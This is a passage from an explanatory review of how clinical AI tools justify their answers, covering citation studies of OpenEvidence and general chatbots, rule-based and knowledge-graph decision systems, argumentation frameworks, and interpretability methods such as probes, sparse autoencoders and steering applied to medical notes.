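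The *Nature Medicine* study also used 100 questions based on real queries from physicians. The general models again outperformed the clinical tools, which did about as well as Google's AI Overview, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks* (2026). Three of twelve physicians rated each answer for correctness, clarity, completeness and safety (Spichak, *Generalist Versus Specialist*, 2026), but not for whether its sources supported it. OpenEvidence has called for a retraction, alleging an undisclosed conflict of interest and flawed methods. The researchers stand by the study and say they disclosed the relevant interests.

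Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, found the opposite. They had 149 physicians compare pairs of answers to 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence. The rival systems were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all with web search. In two of the five ratings, the physicians judged which answer had more authoritative sources and which was easier to verify.

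In the main analysis, physicians saw the answers without citations, so they could judge source quality only by the sources named in the text and by how well-founded an answer sounded. OpenEvidence still led on source quality by 38.8 percentage points (the share of comparisons it won minus the share it lost). Among a separate group who saw the citations, its lead was 59.3 points for source quality and 59.7 for ease of verification, compared with 26.2 for ease of verification in the main analysis. OpenEvidence presents its sources in a way that doctors like. Doctors without an account also preferred its sources, by 44.3 points, so familiarity does not explain the preference.

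However, physicians may have rated an answer easy to verify without verifying it. The median comparison took 127 seconds, in which a physician had to read two answers and give five ratings, so few can have opened many sources. Physicians who rated the same pair agreed on which answer was easier to verify only slightly more than expected by chance. OpenEvidence ran the survey and paid the raters, although none of the researchers works for the company. Only 1.2% of the 12,000 doctors it contacted completed the evaluation.

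OpenAI has published a result for ChatGPT for Clinicians that comes closer to measuring coverage. For 355 examples, three physicians identified the sources that an answer should cite. OpenAI reports that the tool cited those sources more often than human physicians did, according to Ophthalmology Times. The figure is the company's own and does not measure whether the tool described the sources correctly.

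UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) describes a smaller independent study in which the university's pharmacists found that OpenEvidence made dosing errors for a heart drug, including a dangerously high dose. These examples don't establish how often such errors occur, but doctors do look up doses. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at a Boston medical education centre, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups "like a drug dose" and takes difficult cases to a general model.

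### Where retrieval fails

A search can miss the relevant passage. The guideline may use different words from the question, the passage may rank sixth when the model receives only the top five, or the program may have separated a recommendation from the exception in the next paragraph. *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (2026) compared the studies that chatbots cited with those in Cochrane reviews, which aim to gather all the relevant trials on a question. The chatbots missed some of the included studies and cited others that the reviewers had neither included nor excluded. Those other studies could be irrelevant, newly published or useful in some other way, so a poor match with the review isn't always an error. Missed passages are especially hard for a clinician to notice because they leave no citation to check.

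Retrieval can also return guidance that is out of date or meant for somewhere else. A passage about an older troponin test may match the question but give a threshold that is wrong for the more sensitive test the hospital now uses. If the search returns both the old and the new guideline, the model may combine them into advice that neither contains, with an accurate-looking citation to each. Developers can filter by date or issuing body, but clinicians still need to see when two current guidelines disagree.

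Answers can also suit some countries better than others. In *Promise or Precaution*, eleven clinicians in six countries asked OpenEvidence about ten common conditions and stated where they worked. They rated about 88% of the results completely or almost entirely accurate, but results for the US agreed better with management guidelines than results for the other countries did. The clinicians also wrote the paper, and they made only 80 ratings. Still, a doctor in Kenya might reasonably wonder whether a cited recommendation assumes tests or drugs that her hospital lacks.

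A model can also reach the wrong conclusion by misapplying a source. In the Wisconsin study, OpenEvidence answered a question about managing miscarriage by summarising research that didn't apply to it. Mixtral made a similar mistake when it applied fasting thresholds to a two-hour glucose result. Both mistakes can happen even when the source is genuine and every quoted number is correct.

Finally, a citation may have played no part in the answer. If a program searches for support after the model has written a sentence, the citation is a post-hoc explanation. It may be good evidence for the sentence, but it can't show where the sentence came from. Similarly, a model that cites as it writes can settle on reflux and then choose passages about reflux. A passage can also affect the answer without being cited. Because retrieved passages are part of the prompt, an erroneous one might mislead the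 model in the same way as Afolabi and colleagues' wrong hints.

### Checking a claim outside the model

Citations are useful even when a clinician can't see how the model reached its answer. If the model writes that the troponin is raised and links to this morning's laboratory report, the clinician can open the report and check the value. If the value is raised, the statement is true regardless of how the model produced it. A chain of thought can't be checked this way because the model wrote all of it.

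Checking each statement against its cited source doesn't reveal what the assistant left out. An assistant that had wrongly settled on reflux could cite five accurate passages supporting that diagnosis and omit the one about heart attacks. The physician would find no errors in the citations and would have to notice the missing diagnosis herself.

Checking a citation also requires reading the cited passage. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, US and Dutch physicians said that checking the reliability and methods of the sources an AI cited gave them a sense of security. But a sound study in a reputable journal may still not support the assistant's sentence. According to the French-language article *OpenEvidence* (2026), an editorial in *JAMA* makes a similar point: a reference doesn't guarantee that the tool interpreted it correctly or that it fits the patient.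 The same article reports that, depending on the specialty, 35% to 88% of doctors' questions to OpenEvidence fell outside their own field, where they are less likely to notice a misreading without opening the source.

In its help page *ChatGPT for Clinicians*, OpenAI asks clinicians to verify information independently as appropriate. *When fluency outpaces provenance* argues that this adds work after the tool has given a convenient answer, and that some users lack the time, the expertise or access to the papers. Few clinicians will check ten statements for every patient, but clinicians can check the one or two that would change the plan, such as a dose or a referral threshold. Checking is much quicker when the link opens at the highlighted passage, as it did for the myeloma reviewers, than when it opens at the first page of a long guideline.

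## Rules, knowledge graphs and formal arguments

A language model can retrieve the right guideline and still misapply it. One remedy is to reduce the model's role in the decision. The model turns the patient's notes into structured facts, and an explicit structure, such as a set of rules, then determines the decision or limits the options. A symbolic reasoner is a program that derives conclusions from explicit facts and rules, and its record of the rules it applied (the trace) serves as the explanation.

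In the chest-pain clinic, a nurse might type "58M, trop up, ST changes on ECG, nothing else to explain the pain". The model would fill in four fields: troponin raised, ECG abnormal, no other cause, not over 65. The clinic's additive score would then give 2 points and send the patient to a cardiologist that day. In symbols,

$$s = M(x), \qquad d = R(s)$$

where x is the note, M the language model, s the facts, R the rules and d the decision. R always gives the same decision for the same facts. When the physician asks what a normal troponin would change, the program can alter that field and give an exact answer: 1 point, and no fast track.

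Programmers have written guidelines as executable rules since the 1990s, in languages such as Arden Syntax and PROforma. Experts had to write every rule by hand, and the rules could run only on structured data. Language models could help with both problems.

### Guideline trees

Many guidelines already contain flowcharts. For *MedDM*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2023) extracted about 100,000 images from some 5,000 medical textbooks, guidelines and consensus documents. Software and human reviewers narrowed these to 1,202 flowcharts and converted them into decision trees, of which 443 lead to a diagnosis and 759 to a treatment.

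At each branching point, the model receives a question, such as whether the patient has a fever, together with the patient's complaint and the conversation so far. It may answer "yes", "no" or "unable to determine". The first two answers move it to the next point on the tree, and the third makes it ask the patient. The model therefore can't reach a diagnosis outside the current branch. However, if the patient doesn't know the answer, the program gives the model the rest of the branch as text and lets it suggest possible diagnoses, and the step-by-step record ends at that point.

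The program chooses a tree by comparing text vectors, as in ordinary retrieval, so it can choose the wrong tree and still follow it correctly. Graduate students checked that the trees matched the printed flowcharts, but this doesn't establish that the flowcharts were right, and Li and colleagues warn that some may be outdated. Li and colleagues report how well their software recognised flowchart shapes but give no diagnostic accuracy and no test of the explanations, so there is no evidence yet that MedDM's design or its trees improve diagnosis.

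### Guidelines compiled into rules

In MedDM, the model still judges every branching point. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, gave that job to a program. Their system, MedDEx, handled one lung cancer patient as follows:

1. The model read the record and noted that surgeons had removed a 1.8 cm tumour, that one of two nearby lymph nodes contained cancer, and that the tumour had a mutation called EGFR L858R.
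2. A calculator applied the published staging rules for tumour (T), nodes (N) and distant spread (M), and returned T1bN1M0.
3. A second set of rules chose among nine treatment scenarios. With no distant spread and surgery complete, it selected treatment after surgery.
4. The model wrote a plan from the guideline for that scenario. It recommended at least three years of osimertinib, as the patient's own clinician had.

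A rival system missed the positive node and recorded the stage as T1bN0. It still suggested osimertinib, but a clinician who compared that stage with the pathology report would see the mistake at once.

Lu and colleagues tested whether a program follows a guideline better than a model does. They gave both the same patient facts and the correct stage, then compared the scenario each chose with the one implied by the clinician's actual plan.

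| What chose the scenario | Agreement with the clinician |
|---|---|
| Model, given only a list of scenarios | 38.3% |
| Model, also given the guideline's entry rules | 59.5% |
| Model, also asked for a chain of thought | 58.3% |
| Model, also given nine worked examples | 35.4% |
| Rule program | 79.9% |

Most of the program's advantage came from patients whose cancer had spread. For these patients, the program agreed with the clinician 86.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the best prompt. Choosing a scenario for them depends on mutations and earlier treatment. For other patients, the difference was about four percentage points. When the researchers measured agreement only on the broad group of scenarios, the model with a chain of thought did as well as the program (94.2%).

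Lu and colleagues tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Larger models would probably follow written rules more reliably. The researchers used two larger models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to write the rule code, then checked the code themselves without independent clinicians.

Results on two other datasets depended on how far the rules could narrow the options. On 7,458 cases from MEGA-CDP, MedDEx reached the right conclusion 96.3% of the time with Qwen3-8B, compared with 83.7% for the best alternative. This high agreement is unsurprising, because the rules and the correct answers came from the same decision trees. On MedGUIDE, where several options can remain after the rules have run, MedDEx led by only 0.3 points (69.7% against 69.4%). It used 2 model calls per question, compared with 20.7 for a system in which several models discuss the case.

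Lu and colleagues also compared two explanations of the same calculated stage. A language model used as a judge scored the reasoning at 70.8 out of 100 when the explanation listed the rule behind each category, and at 46.5 when it was the model's own account. No clinician took part in this comparison. The higher-scoring explanation is also the one a safety officer would want, because it is faithful, at least to the calculation.

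### Translating a guideline automatically

Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, had Claude Opus 4.5 translate cancer guidelines from NICE, the body that issues clinical guidance for England and Wales. The model first lists the medical terms, then defines relations between them, and finally writes rules such as this one:

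`offer("pancreatic protocol CT") :- have("pancreatic abnormalities"), not have("jaundice").`

The recommendation comes before `:-` and the conditions come after it. A clinician can read the rule beside the original sentence and correct it before the system is used with any patients.

Three clinicians reviewed the rules. On the lung cancer guideline, they judged about 55% of the translations correct. The most common fault was a missing detail, such as the word "urgent". The model also repeatedly failed to represent the order of events in "offer a pancreatic protocol CT scan before draining the bile duct". The model produced no rule for some sentences, often because they concerned how hospitals should organise services.

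Oncologists then wrote 20 vignettes about pancreatic cancer. The program made 59 of the 77 recommendations that the guideline called for and 7 that the guideline did not call for. Its F1 score, which accounts for both omissions and extra recommendations, was 82.5%. Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the errors to missing or extra patient facts. But 7 of the 18 omissions were of the same recommendation, which the program missed for every patient who should have received it. This suggests a systematic mismatch between the rule and the facts the model extracts, rather than occasional misreading.

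*MedGuideX* (2026) instead uses such rules to train a language model, after converting recommendations into decision trees and then into small Python programs. The model may learn the guideline's logic this way, but it still makes the decisions at the bedside, so the clinician no longer gets a trace of the rules behind each decision.

### Knowledge graphs that suggest diagnoses

A knowledge graph stores medical concepts as points and the relations between them as links, such as the link between pneumonia and the fever it can cause. *Leveraging Medical Knowledge Graphs Into Large Language Models for Diagnosis Prediction* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces DR.KNOWS, which searches for paths, or chains of links, from a patient's findings to possible diagnoses. Its graph comes from the Unified Medical Language System, a US collection of medical vocabularies with 4.5 million concepts and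 15 million relations. A physician cut the 270 types of relation to the 107 most useful for diagnosis.

Software first identifies the medical concepts in a progress note. A neural network then scores the links from each concept by how well they fit the note, follows the best ones for up to two steps, and adds the resulting paths to the language model's prompt. For instance, the search can reach pneumonia from fever, cough and sepsis.

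The paths were often wrong. On intensive-care notes, the version with the best combined score found 37% of the recorded diagnoses, and only 19% of its suggestions were correct. Adding the paths to a prompt with five worked examples still raised GPT-3.5's F-score for diagnoses from 21.0 to 26.0. T5, a smaller model that the researchers had fine-tuned, improved only from 26.2 to 27.8.

Two medical professionals compared GPT-3.5's explanations for 92 notes. They judged the reasoning correct in 55% with paths and 50% without. Diagnoses or support for them were missing in 16% with paths and 10% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

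A language model doesn't have to use the knowledge-graph paths in its prompt. In one case, DR.KNOWS correctly supplied a path to cirrhosis of the liver, but GPT-3.5 left cirrhosis out of its answer. In the same case, the note contained the phrase "no known drug allergies", but the software picked out "drug allergy" and followed it to an allergy to a particular antihistamine. Displaying such paths as the explanation would misrepresent the decision, because the model can reach its answer without any of them.

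A path through a knowledge graph describes medicine in general rather than a particular patient. *Knowledge Graph Augmented Large Language Models for Disease Prediction* (2025) takes the shortest paths between findings and a disease, has GPT-4o select up to five, and prompts a model to develop them into an explanation of the prediction. The links may all be true even if the patient's illness arose some other way. *VeriLLMed* (2026) instead uses a graph to check a model's reasoning, by comparing the path the model states with reference paths. This can expose a medically false step, but it can't show whether the stated path produced the answer.

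### Knowledge graphs that license recommendations

The CKG Clinical Explanation Engine gives the graph much more control over decisions. *Proof-Grounded Patient-Specific Clinical Explanations from Knowledge-Graph Reasoning* (Das, Sil and Sarkar, 2026) describes the engine, which is designed to recommend an action only if a rule supports it and a fixed catalogue lists it. An earlier program scores how well the patient fits each disease. The engine converts that program's output into facts, applies rules to them, and records the premises, rule, conclusion and reason at each step.

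For every finding, the engine separately tracks whether anyone measured it, how fully the graph could represent the measurement, and whether the result supports the disease. One patient with suspected dengue had thickened blood and slightly low platelets, both of which supported the diagnosis. The white-cell result did not support it, but the engine still recorded the white-cell count as measured. Nobody had done an NS1 test, which detects a protein from the dengue virus. A rule lets the engine recommend a test if decisive evidence is missing and the catalogue lists the test for that disease.

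To see whether these distinctions matter, Das and colleagues used the engine to assess each of 30 patients for three diseases, once normally and once with partial or unsupportive findings treated as missing. The recommendations changed in 20 of the 90 comparisons. In 10 dengue cases, the engine no longer counted thickened blood as a warning sign, so it recommended rest and fluids instead of urgent review. In the other 10, it recommended a test because it treated existing evidence as missing.

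The larger evaluation covered 11,289 patients with data on dengue, malaria or influenza, but it checked only the system's records, confirming, for example, that every source file existed and that numbers matched across spreadsheets. A separate checker caught all 450 errors that the researchers had planted in the traces. These checks do not show that the advice was clinically right. The two clinical authors reviewed the recommendation policy but not the rest of the medical knowledge.

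The tests also involved no language model. The patient data came from tables, and fixed templates produced the reports. Das and colleagues leave it to future work to have a language model phrase the approved content. Their results therefore concern the rules and the trace. A hospital that starts from free-text notes would add a source of error they did not measure.

### Arguments that attack one another

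Rules and graphs require someone to write down the medical knowledge in advance. Argumentation systems can instead have language models propose reasons for and against a decision, then use a formal procedure to determine which reasons to accept. The procedure goes back to the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung, who in 1995 represented a dispute as a set of arguments and a list of which arguments attack which others.

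Consider an invented patient with an irregular heartbeat that can cause clots, who may need an anticoagulant:

- A: Give an anticoagulant, because the risk of stroke is high.
- B: The patient had a stomach bleed two weeks ago. (B attacks A.)
- C: Doctors found and treated the ulcer that bled. (C attacks B.)

An argument is defended if every attack on it meets a counterattack from an argument already accepted. If S is the set accepted so far, the next set is

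$$F(S) = \{a : \text{for every } b \text{ that attacks } a, \text{ some } c \in S \text{ attacks } b\}$$

The program starts with nothing accepted and repeats this step until the accepted set stops changing. With only A and B, nothing attacks B, so the program accepts it. A remains undefended, so the system does not support the anticoagulant.

Adding C reverses the result. Nothing attacks C, so the program accepts it in the first round. In the second round it accepts A, because C attacks B, A's only attacker. The final set is A and C, and the system supports the anticoagulant.

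The physician now opens the endoscopy report and finds that the ulcer showed no sign of recent bleeding, so the blood may have come from somewhere else. She adds this as argument D, which attacks C.

| Arguments in the dispute | Accepted in round 1 | Final set | Anticoagulant supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | B | B | No |
| A, B, C | C | A, C | Yes |
| A, B, C, D | D | B, D | No |

She has contested one claim and can see exactly how it changed the advice, which she could not do with the clinic's chat assistant.

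The procedure treats every attack as either succeeding or failing, so it gives the same answer whether the patient's yearly stroke risk is 2% or 12%. It won't suggest waiting another two weeks unless someone proposes that as an argument, and it doesn't check whether any argument is true.

### ArgMed-Agents

*ArgMed-Agents* (Hong, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) uses language models to write the arguments. One model proposes a treatment and another questions it on points such as supporting evidence, side effects and alternatives. If the proposal fails a question, the first model writes a new argument that attacks it. A solver then looks for treatments that survive these attacks.

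One exam question concerned an 18-year-old woman with migraine and a tremor. The system proposed valproic acid, propranolol and verapamil, then generated two arguments against valproic acid. One was its side effects, including liver damage and birth defects, and the other was the risk of worsening her tremor. That left propranolol and verapamil as options. Propranolol is also a standard treatment for this kind of tremor, so a doctor would probably choose it, but none of the arguments included this use.

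*ArgMed-Agents* defines an acceptable argument more loosely than Dung does, requiring an answer to only one attack rather than to all of them. Taken literally, this definition would accept valproic acid too. The three drugs attack one another because the patient should take only one, so verapamil answers propranolol's attack on valproic acid by attacking propranolol, while the safety objections to valproic acid go unanswered. The reported result fits Dung's definition, but a developer who followed the paper's written definition could build a system that recommends a drug despite an unanswered safety objection.

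On 300 MedQA questions, GPT-4 scored 83.3% with ArgMed-Agents, 71.4% with chain-of-thought prompting and 67.8% when it answered directly. On PubMedQA, the scores were 81.6%, 77.2% and 72.9%. ArgMed-Agents used up to eight exchanges per question, so some of the gain may come from extra computation. The researchers did not compare it with a discussion of similar length that had no solver.

Hong and colleagues tested the explanations by training another language model to predict the system's decision from the record of its reasoning. It was right for 91% of 100 questions with ArgMed-Agents, 73% with a chain of thought and 95% with an older rule-based system. These results show that the record usually contains enough to identify the decision. The test does not measure whether the record contains what a clinician would need to know, such as how the advice would change for a slightly different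 patient.

They also proposed that the system has made a reasoning error if, and only if, no treatment survives. This rule does not hold as stated, because they found an error in only 63% of the cases where none survived. An empty result is still a reasonable signal to refer the case to a person, but a surviving treatment is not guaranteed to be correct, since GPT-4 still answered about 17% of the MedQA questions wrongly.

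### The model's reading of the note

In all these designs, the trace can be faithful only to the symbolic step. It shows how R turned the facts into a decision, but not how M turned the note into facts. If the model takes a raised troponin from a year-old report, the clinic's score still adds the points correctly, and its trace accurately records one point for troponin. But the patient's troponin may now be normal.

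Hidden influences can also enter at this stage. If a referral letter mentions a heart attack, the model may be more likely to label a borderline ECG abnormal, just as wrong hints swayed models in Afolabi and colleagues' study. The trace would show only "ECG abnormal". Similarly, in argumentation, the solver's output shows why C defeats B, but not why the model proposed C or left out the patient's kidney disease.

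Errors in reading the record greatly reduced MedDEx's agreement with clinicians. Its rules agreed with clinicians 79.9% of the time when the correct stage was supplied, but only 67.0% when the system had to work out the stage from the record. Agreement fell to 24.7% when Lu and colleagues kept the same rules but replaced the structured facts with a free-text summary and a stage guessed by the model.

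The staging calculator is the clearest example of the problem. Using facts that Qwen2.5-7B extracted from English records, it got T right for 52.5% of patients, N for 70.8% and M for 67.4%. It got all three right for only 26.9%, close to the 25% we would expect if the errors were independent (0.525 × 0.708 × 0.674). The calculator applies its rules identically every time, so most of the errors probably came from the extracted facts. Without the calculator, the model got all three right for only 8.1%, so the rules still helped considerably.

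Structured facts are easy to check. A physician can compare the four fields in the clinic's score with the record faster than reading a page of reasoning, and it would be faster still if each field linked to the sentence it came from. An empty field also shows that something is missing, which is easy to overlook in a chain of thought. But the rules cannot use a fact that has no field, such as the patient's refusal of a treatment.

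A system may use the language model again after the rules have run. MedDEx gives the model the selected guideline and the full patient record, and relies on it to write a plan that stays within the decision. Clinicians would need to compare the plan with the trace to be sure that the plan does so.

### Missing facts and missing rules

The NICE rules treat anything absent from the patient's facts as false. Under the rule shown earlier, the program offers the CT scan whether the note rules out jaundice or never mentions it. The nurse in the chest-pain clinic made the same mistake when she entered zero for a pending troponin result. Gupta and colleagues recommend that a working system distinguish absent findings from unknown ones, as the CKG engine is meant to do.

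A missing rule is harder to notice, because the program follows only the rules it has. The 20 pancreatic cancer vignettes used only about 64% of the translated rules, so they did not test the rest. Knowledge graphs have similar gaps. *Refining Diagnosis Paths for Medical Diagnosis based on an Augmented Knowledge Graph* (2022) describes a graph covering more than 380 diseases. The graph's diagnostic paths are valid but usually incomplete, and may omit alternatives and rare conditions. The paper proposes learning additional paths from patient data and having medical experts check them.

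### Patients with several diseases

Specialist societies usually write guidelines for one disease at a time, so two sound rules can conflict when a patient has two diseases. *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (Xie and Du, 2026) looked for such conflicts in 12 Chinese guidelines on SGLT2 inhibitors, drugs for diabetes, heart failure and kidney disease. Language models translated the recommendations into logic, and a solver checked whether any patient could meet the conditions of two rules with opposing advice.

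About nine in ten conflicts between rules arose only where two groups of patients overlapped. For example, one rule may favour a drug to protect the kidneys while another advises against it because of low blood pressure. Each rule is reasonable by itself, and the two conflict only for patients with both conditions. Just 37 pairs of rules gave opposing advice for exactly the same patients.

The solver system scored an F1 of 0.861 for detecting conflicts, compared with 0.298 for GPT-5 working from the text. The test may favour the solver system, because the researchers built the test from that system's expert-corrected output. An expert also checked 565 translated rules and found errors in about a fifth. More than half of the faulty rules had lost their context. For instance, a recommendation from a section on type 2 diabetes could become a rule that didn't mention diabetes and so applied to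 everyone.

The solver can detect a conflict when the kidney rule and the blood-pressure rule both apply, but someone has to decide which matters more for the patient. Argumentation can display the disagreement and let a clinician add a reason. As the anticoagulant case shows, it can't weigh a stroke against a bleed unless someone supplies the priorities.

### Upkeep

Building these structures takes specialists' time. For *DiReCT* (2024), eight specialists used guidelines and their own experience to build diagnostic graphs for five fields, including cardiology and neurology. Language models can now produce a first draft much faster, but clinicians still have to read every rule because of the error rates found in the NICE and SGLT2 studies.

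They would also have to do so repeatedly. One of the guidelines that Gupta and colleagues used was updated in January and April 2026. Rerunning the translation is easy, but it may change rules even where the guideline has stayed the same. Unless the software preserves those rules, reviewers can't safely check only the amended paragraphs. Until someone installs the update, the program will keep applying the old rules, and its trace will look as orderly as before.

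Rules make an outdated threshold easier to find and correct. If a new edition of the lung cancer staging rules changes a size limit, a programmer can update that number in MedDEx's calculator and rerun past cases to see which patients the change affects. A language model that has learned both the old and new limits has no single place to make that correction.

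## Reading and changing the model's internal features

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find and change parts of a language model's internal processing, much as a programmer can find and change a rule in a program. They try to identify the internal values that represent a finding or a patient's sex, then test what those values do. *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes using sparse autoencoders, one of the field's main tools, in medicine. For example, if a model recommended an unsafe drug, the tool might reveal whether the model had failed to use an allergy recorded in the notes or had learned a false association in training. The article reports no clinical test, but several groups ran relevant experiments on patient notes in 2025 and 2026.

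### Activations and linear probes

For every token, each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, has 28 layers, each with 3,584 numbers per token. A concept such as sepsis usually corresponds to a direction, a pattern of increases and decreases across many of these numbers. In an invented model with two numbers per token, sepsis might add (2, 1) and female sex (−1, 2). The activations for a woman with sepsis would then be (1, 3), and a reader couldn't identify either fact from one number alone.

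A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads one concept from the activations. Researchers run the model on notes that people have labelled as sepsis or not, record the activations h, and fit weights w and a constant b:

$$P(\text{sepsis} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

In the two-number model, the weights (2, 1) give a score w·h of 5 for every patient with sepsis and 0 for every patient without it, so the probe detects sepsis regardless of sex. Researchers usually report the AUC, the probability that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

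A probe can find information that is missing from the model's answer. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 400 triage cases, 144 of which involved a hazard such as anaphylaxis. A probe separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.982, but the model's replies flagged only 45% of the hazards. The paper describes this as a 53-point gap between the model's internal information and its output.

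That figure exaggerates the gap. It is the difference between an AUC and a detection rate, which are different measures. The keyword search used to score the replies also missed warnings that were phrased less directly, and a better search raised the detection rate to 73%. The probe's task was also easier than it seems, because a physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazard cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that recognised only who had written each case would have an AUC of about 0.83.

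*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) found a smaller gap with better controls. Two models almost always answered "no" when asked whether an X-ray showed a collapsed lung, but probes on their activations detected the condition with an AUC of 0.72 to 0.75. Removing the direction for chest drains, which doctors use to treat a collapsed lung, changed the AUC by at most 0.067, which suggests the probes weren't mainly detecting the drains. The information was strongest in the late layers of models that answered well, but in the failing models it was strongest in the early layers and faded before the output.

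### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only the concept that researchers choose to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that searches for many concepts at once, without labels. It works on the activations x from one layer of the language model. An encoder converts them into a much longer list of features c, and a decoder tries to rebuild the original activations from that list:

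$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,c + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts the weights W and constants b to minimise

$$L(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha \|c\|_1$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is α times the sum of the feature values. Using a feature therefore lowers the loss only if it reduces the error by more than it increases the penalty. Without the penalty, the encoder could use thousands of features for every token, and none would need to match a recognisable concept.

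Suppose a note contains the invented sentence "72F, febrile, BP 80/45, lactate 4.8".

1. The language model processes the sentence as usual, and software copies the 3,584 activations at the last token from a middle layer. Attention has already mixed in information from the earlier words.
2. The encoder turns them into 16,384 feature values. In this example, three are above zero: 6, 3 and 1. If α is 0.1, they add 1 to the loss.
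3. The decoder multiplies each active feature's direction by its value and adds the results, which gives an approximate copy of the original activations.
4. Researchers look at other notes that strongly activate each feature. If the first responds to severe infections and the third to female patients, they might label them "sepsis" and "female".

In *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026) looked for diagnostic features in 11 open models. They sorted 8,617 hospital discharge summaries by main billing code into 17 broad groups, such as circulatory or respiratory disease. The best single features had AUCs of 0.70 to 0.92, depending on the model. Probes with access to all the activations reached 0.90 to 0.93 in ten of the models.

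The features responded to more than disease names. In the Qwen models, the researchers tested each group's ten best features on a diagnosis alone, such as "acute myocardial infarction". On average, only two or three of the ten were active, and fewer than one was active on full notes from a neighbouring group.

### Activation patching

Finding a feature for sepsis shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. To test that, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answer changes.

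Activation patching copies a model's internal values, called activations, from one case into another. Suppose the chest-pain clinic's assistant receives two cases that differ only in the patient's sex. It gives "fast track" a probability of 80% for the man and 60% for the woman. Researchers save the activations at one layer and token from the man's case, then run the woman's case with those values in place of the original ones. If the probability rises to 75%, the swap has removed three quarters of the difference. Repeating this at other layers and tokens shows where in the model the patient's sex affects the advice.

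Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, used patching on OLMo-7B-Instruct. When the model wrote vignettes about multiple sclerosis, 94% of the patients were women. The researchers copied activations from the word "Male" in the sentence "The patient is Male" into the disease name in the prompt. They scored each swap as

$$\frac{p_* - p}{1 - p}$$

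where p is the probability of the word "Male" before the swap and p\* the probability after it. The effect was strongest in the middle of the network, at layer 18. Doubling the copied values there made every patient male. Race was harder to change, because the model represented it across more layers.

They then tested a clinical judgement by removing references to sex from hospital summaries of 1,000 women with anxiety and asking the model whether each patient was at risk of depression. The model answered yes 3.5 percentage points more often when they patched in "female" rather than "male". Women are diagnosed with depression more often than men, so the difference isn't necessarily an error.

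Stating the patient's sex in the prompt produced almost the same difference, 3.6 points. A hospital that only wants to know whether sex changes the advice can therefore test this by editing the note. Patching adds information about where the effect arises. The two methods agreed less well on race. The model classified Black patients as at risk 8.25 points more often than white patients with patching, compared with 4.3 points when the prompt stated their race.

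### Steering

Steering raises or lowers a feature while the model produces its answer. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, increased one feature r by a multiple β of the largest feature value and passed the result through the decoder:

$$c'_r = c_r + \beta \max_i c_i, \qquad x' = W_{\text{dec}}\,c' + b_{\text{dec}}$$

For the chest-pain pair, researchers could strengthen the "female" feature in the man's case and check whether the assistant becomes less likely to recommend the fast track.

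Ahsan and Wallace studied race in two Gemma 2 models. The feature that best predicted that a patient was Black responded to "African American", but also to cocaine, gunshot wounds and incarceration. When they increased this feature's activation, the share of patients whom the models judged at risk of becoming belligerent rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. A similar feature for white patients had little effect. None of the models' written reasons mentioned race.

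These figures show that the association exists, but not how strongly it affects ordinary patients. Ahsan and Wallace chose the steering strength partly because it produced many "yes" answers. The feature also responds to violence, so raising it may have suggested a violent patient as well as a Black one.

Setting the feature to zero reduced stereotyping when the models invented patients. The table shows the share of invented patients who were Black.

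| Condition | No change | Instruction to avoid stereotypes | Feature set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Changing the models' internal features helped much less with more realistic decisions, such as judging risk from a hospital summary or deciding whether to give pain relief. Removing a whole set of race features changed the models' preference for "yes" over "no" by at most 2.9%. A plain instruction not to make assumptions about race reduced the racial difference in four of five tests but overcorrected in the fifth.

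Vaidyanathan and colleagues steered models toward diagnoses. Adding the direction for the correct disease group raised the probability of the right answer by 4 to 8 percentage points in the Qwen models, but by less than 2 in the Gemma models. In two of the Gemma models, random directions worked just as well. The researchers could read the disease group at almost any layer, but steering worked best in the second half of the Qwen models. In one Qwen model, steering there had more than ten times the effect it had at other layers where the group was equally easy to read.

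When three models wrote their own diagnoses, steering produced 1.1 to 2.3 more correct disease groups per hundred cases. However, the researchers got these gains by always steering toward the correct group. They argue that a hospital would know which department was using the model. But a patient in a cardiology clinic may have a lung problem, and steering toward the wrong group made the diagnoses worse. Telling a model that it was a specialist in the right field raised accuracy by 2.9 to 11.2 points on a multiple-choice version of the task, and naming the wrong specialty did little harm.

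### Correcting missed hazards

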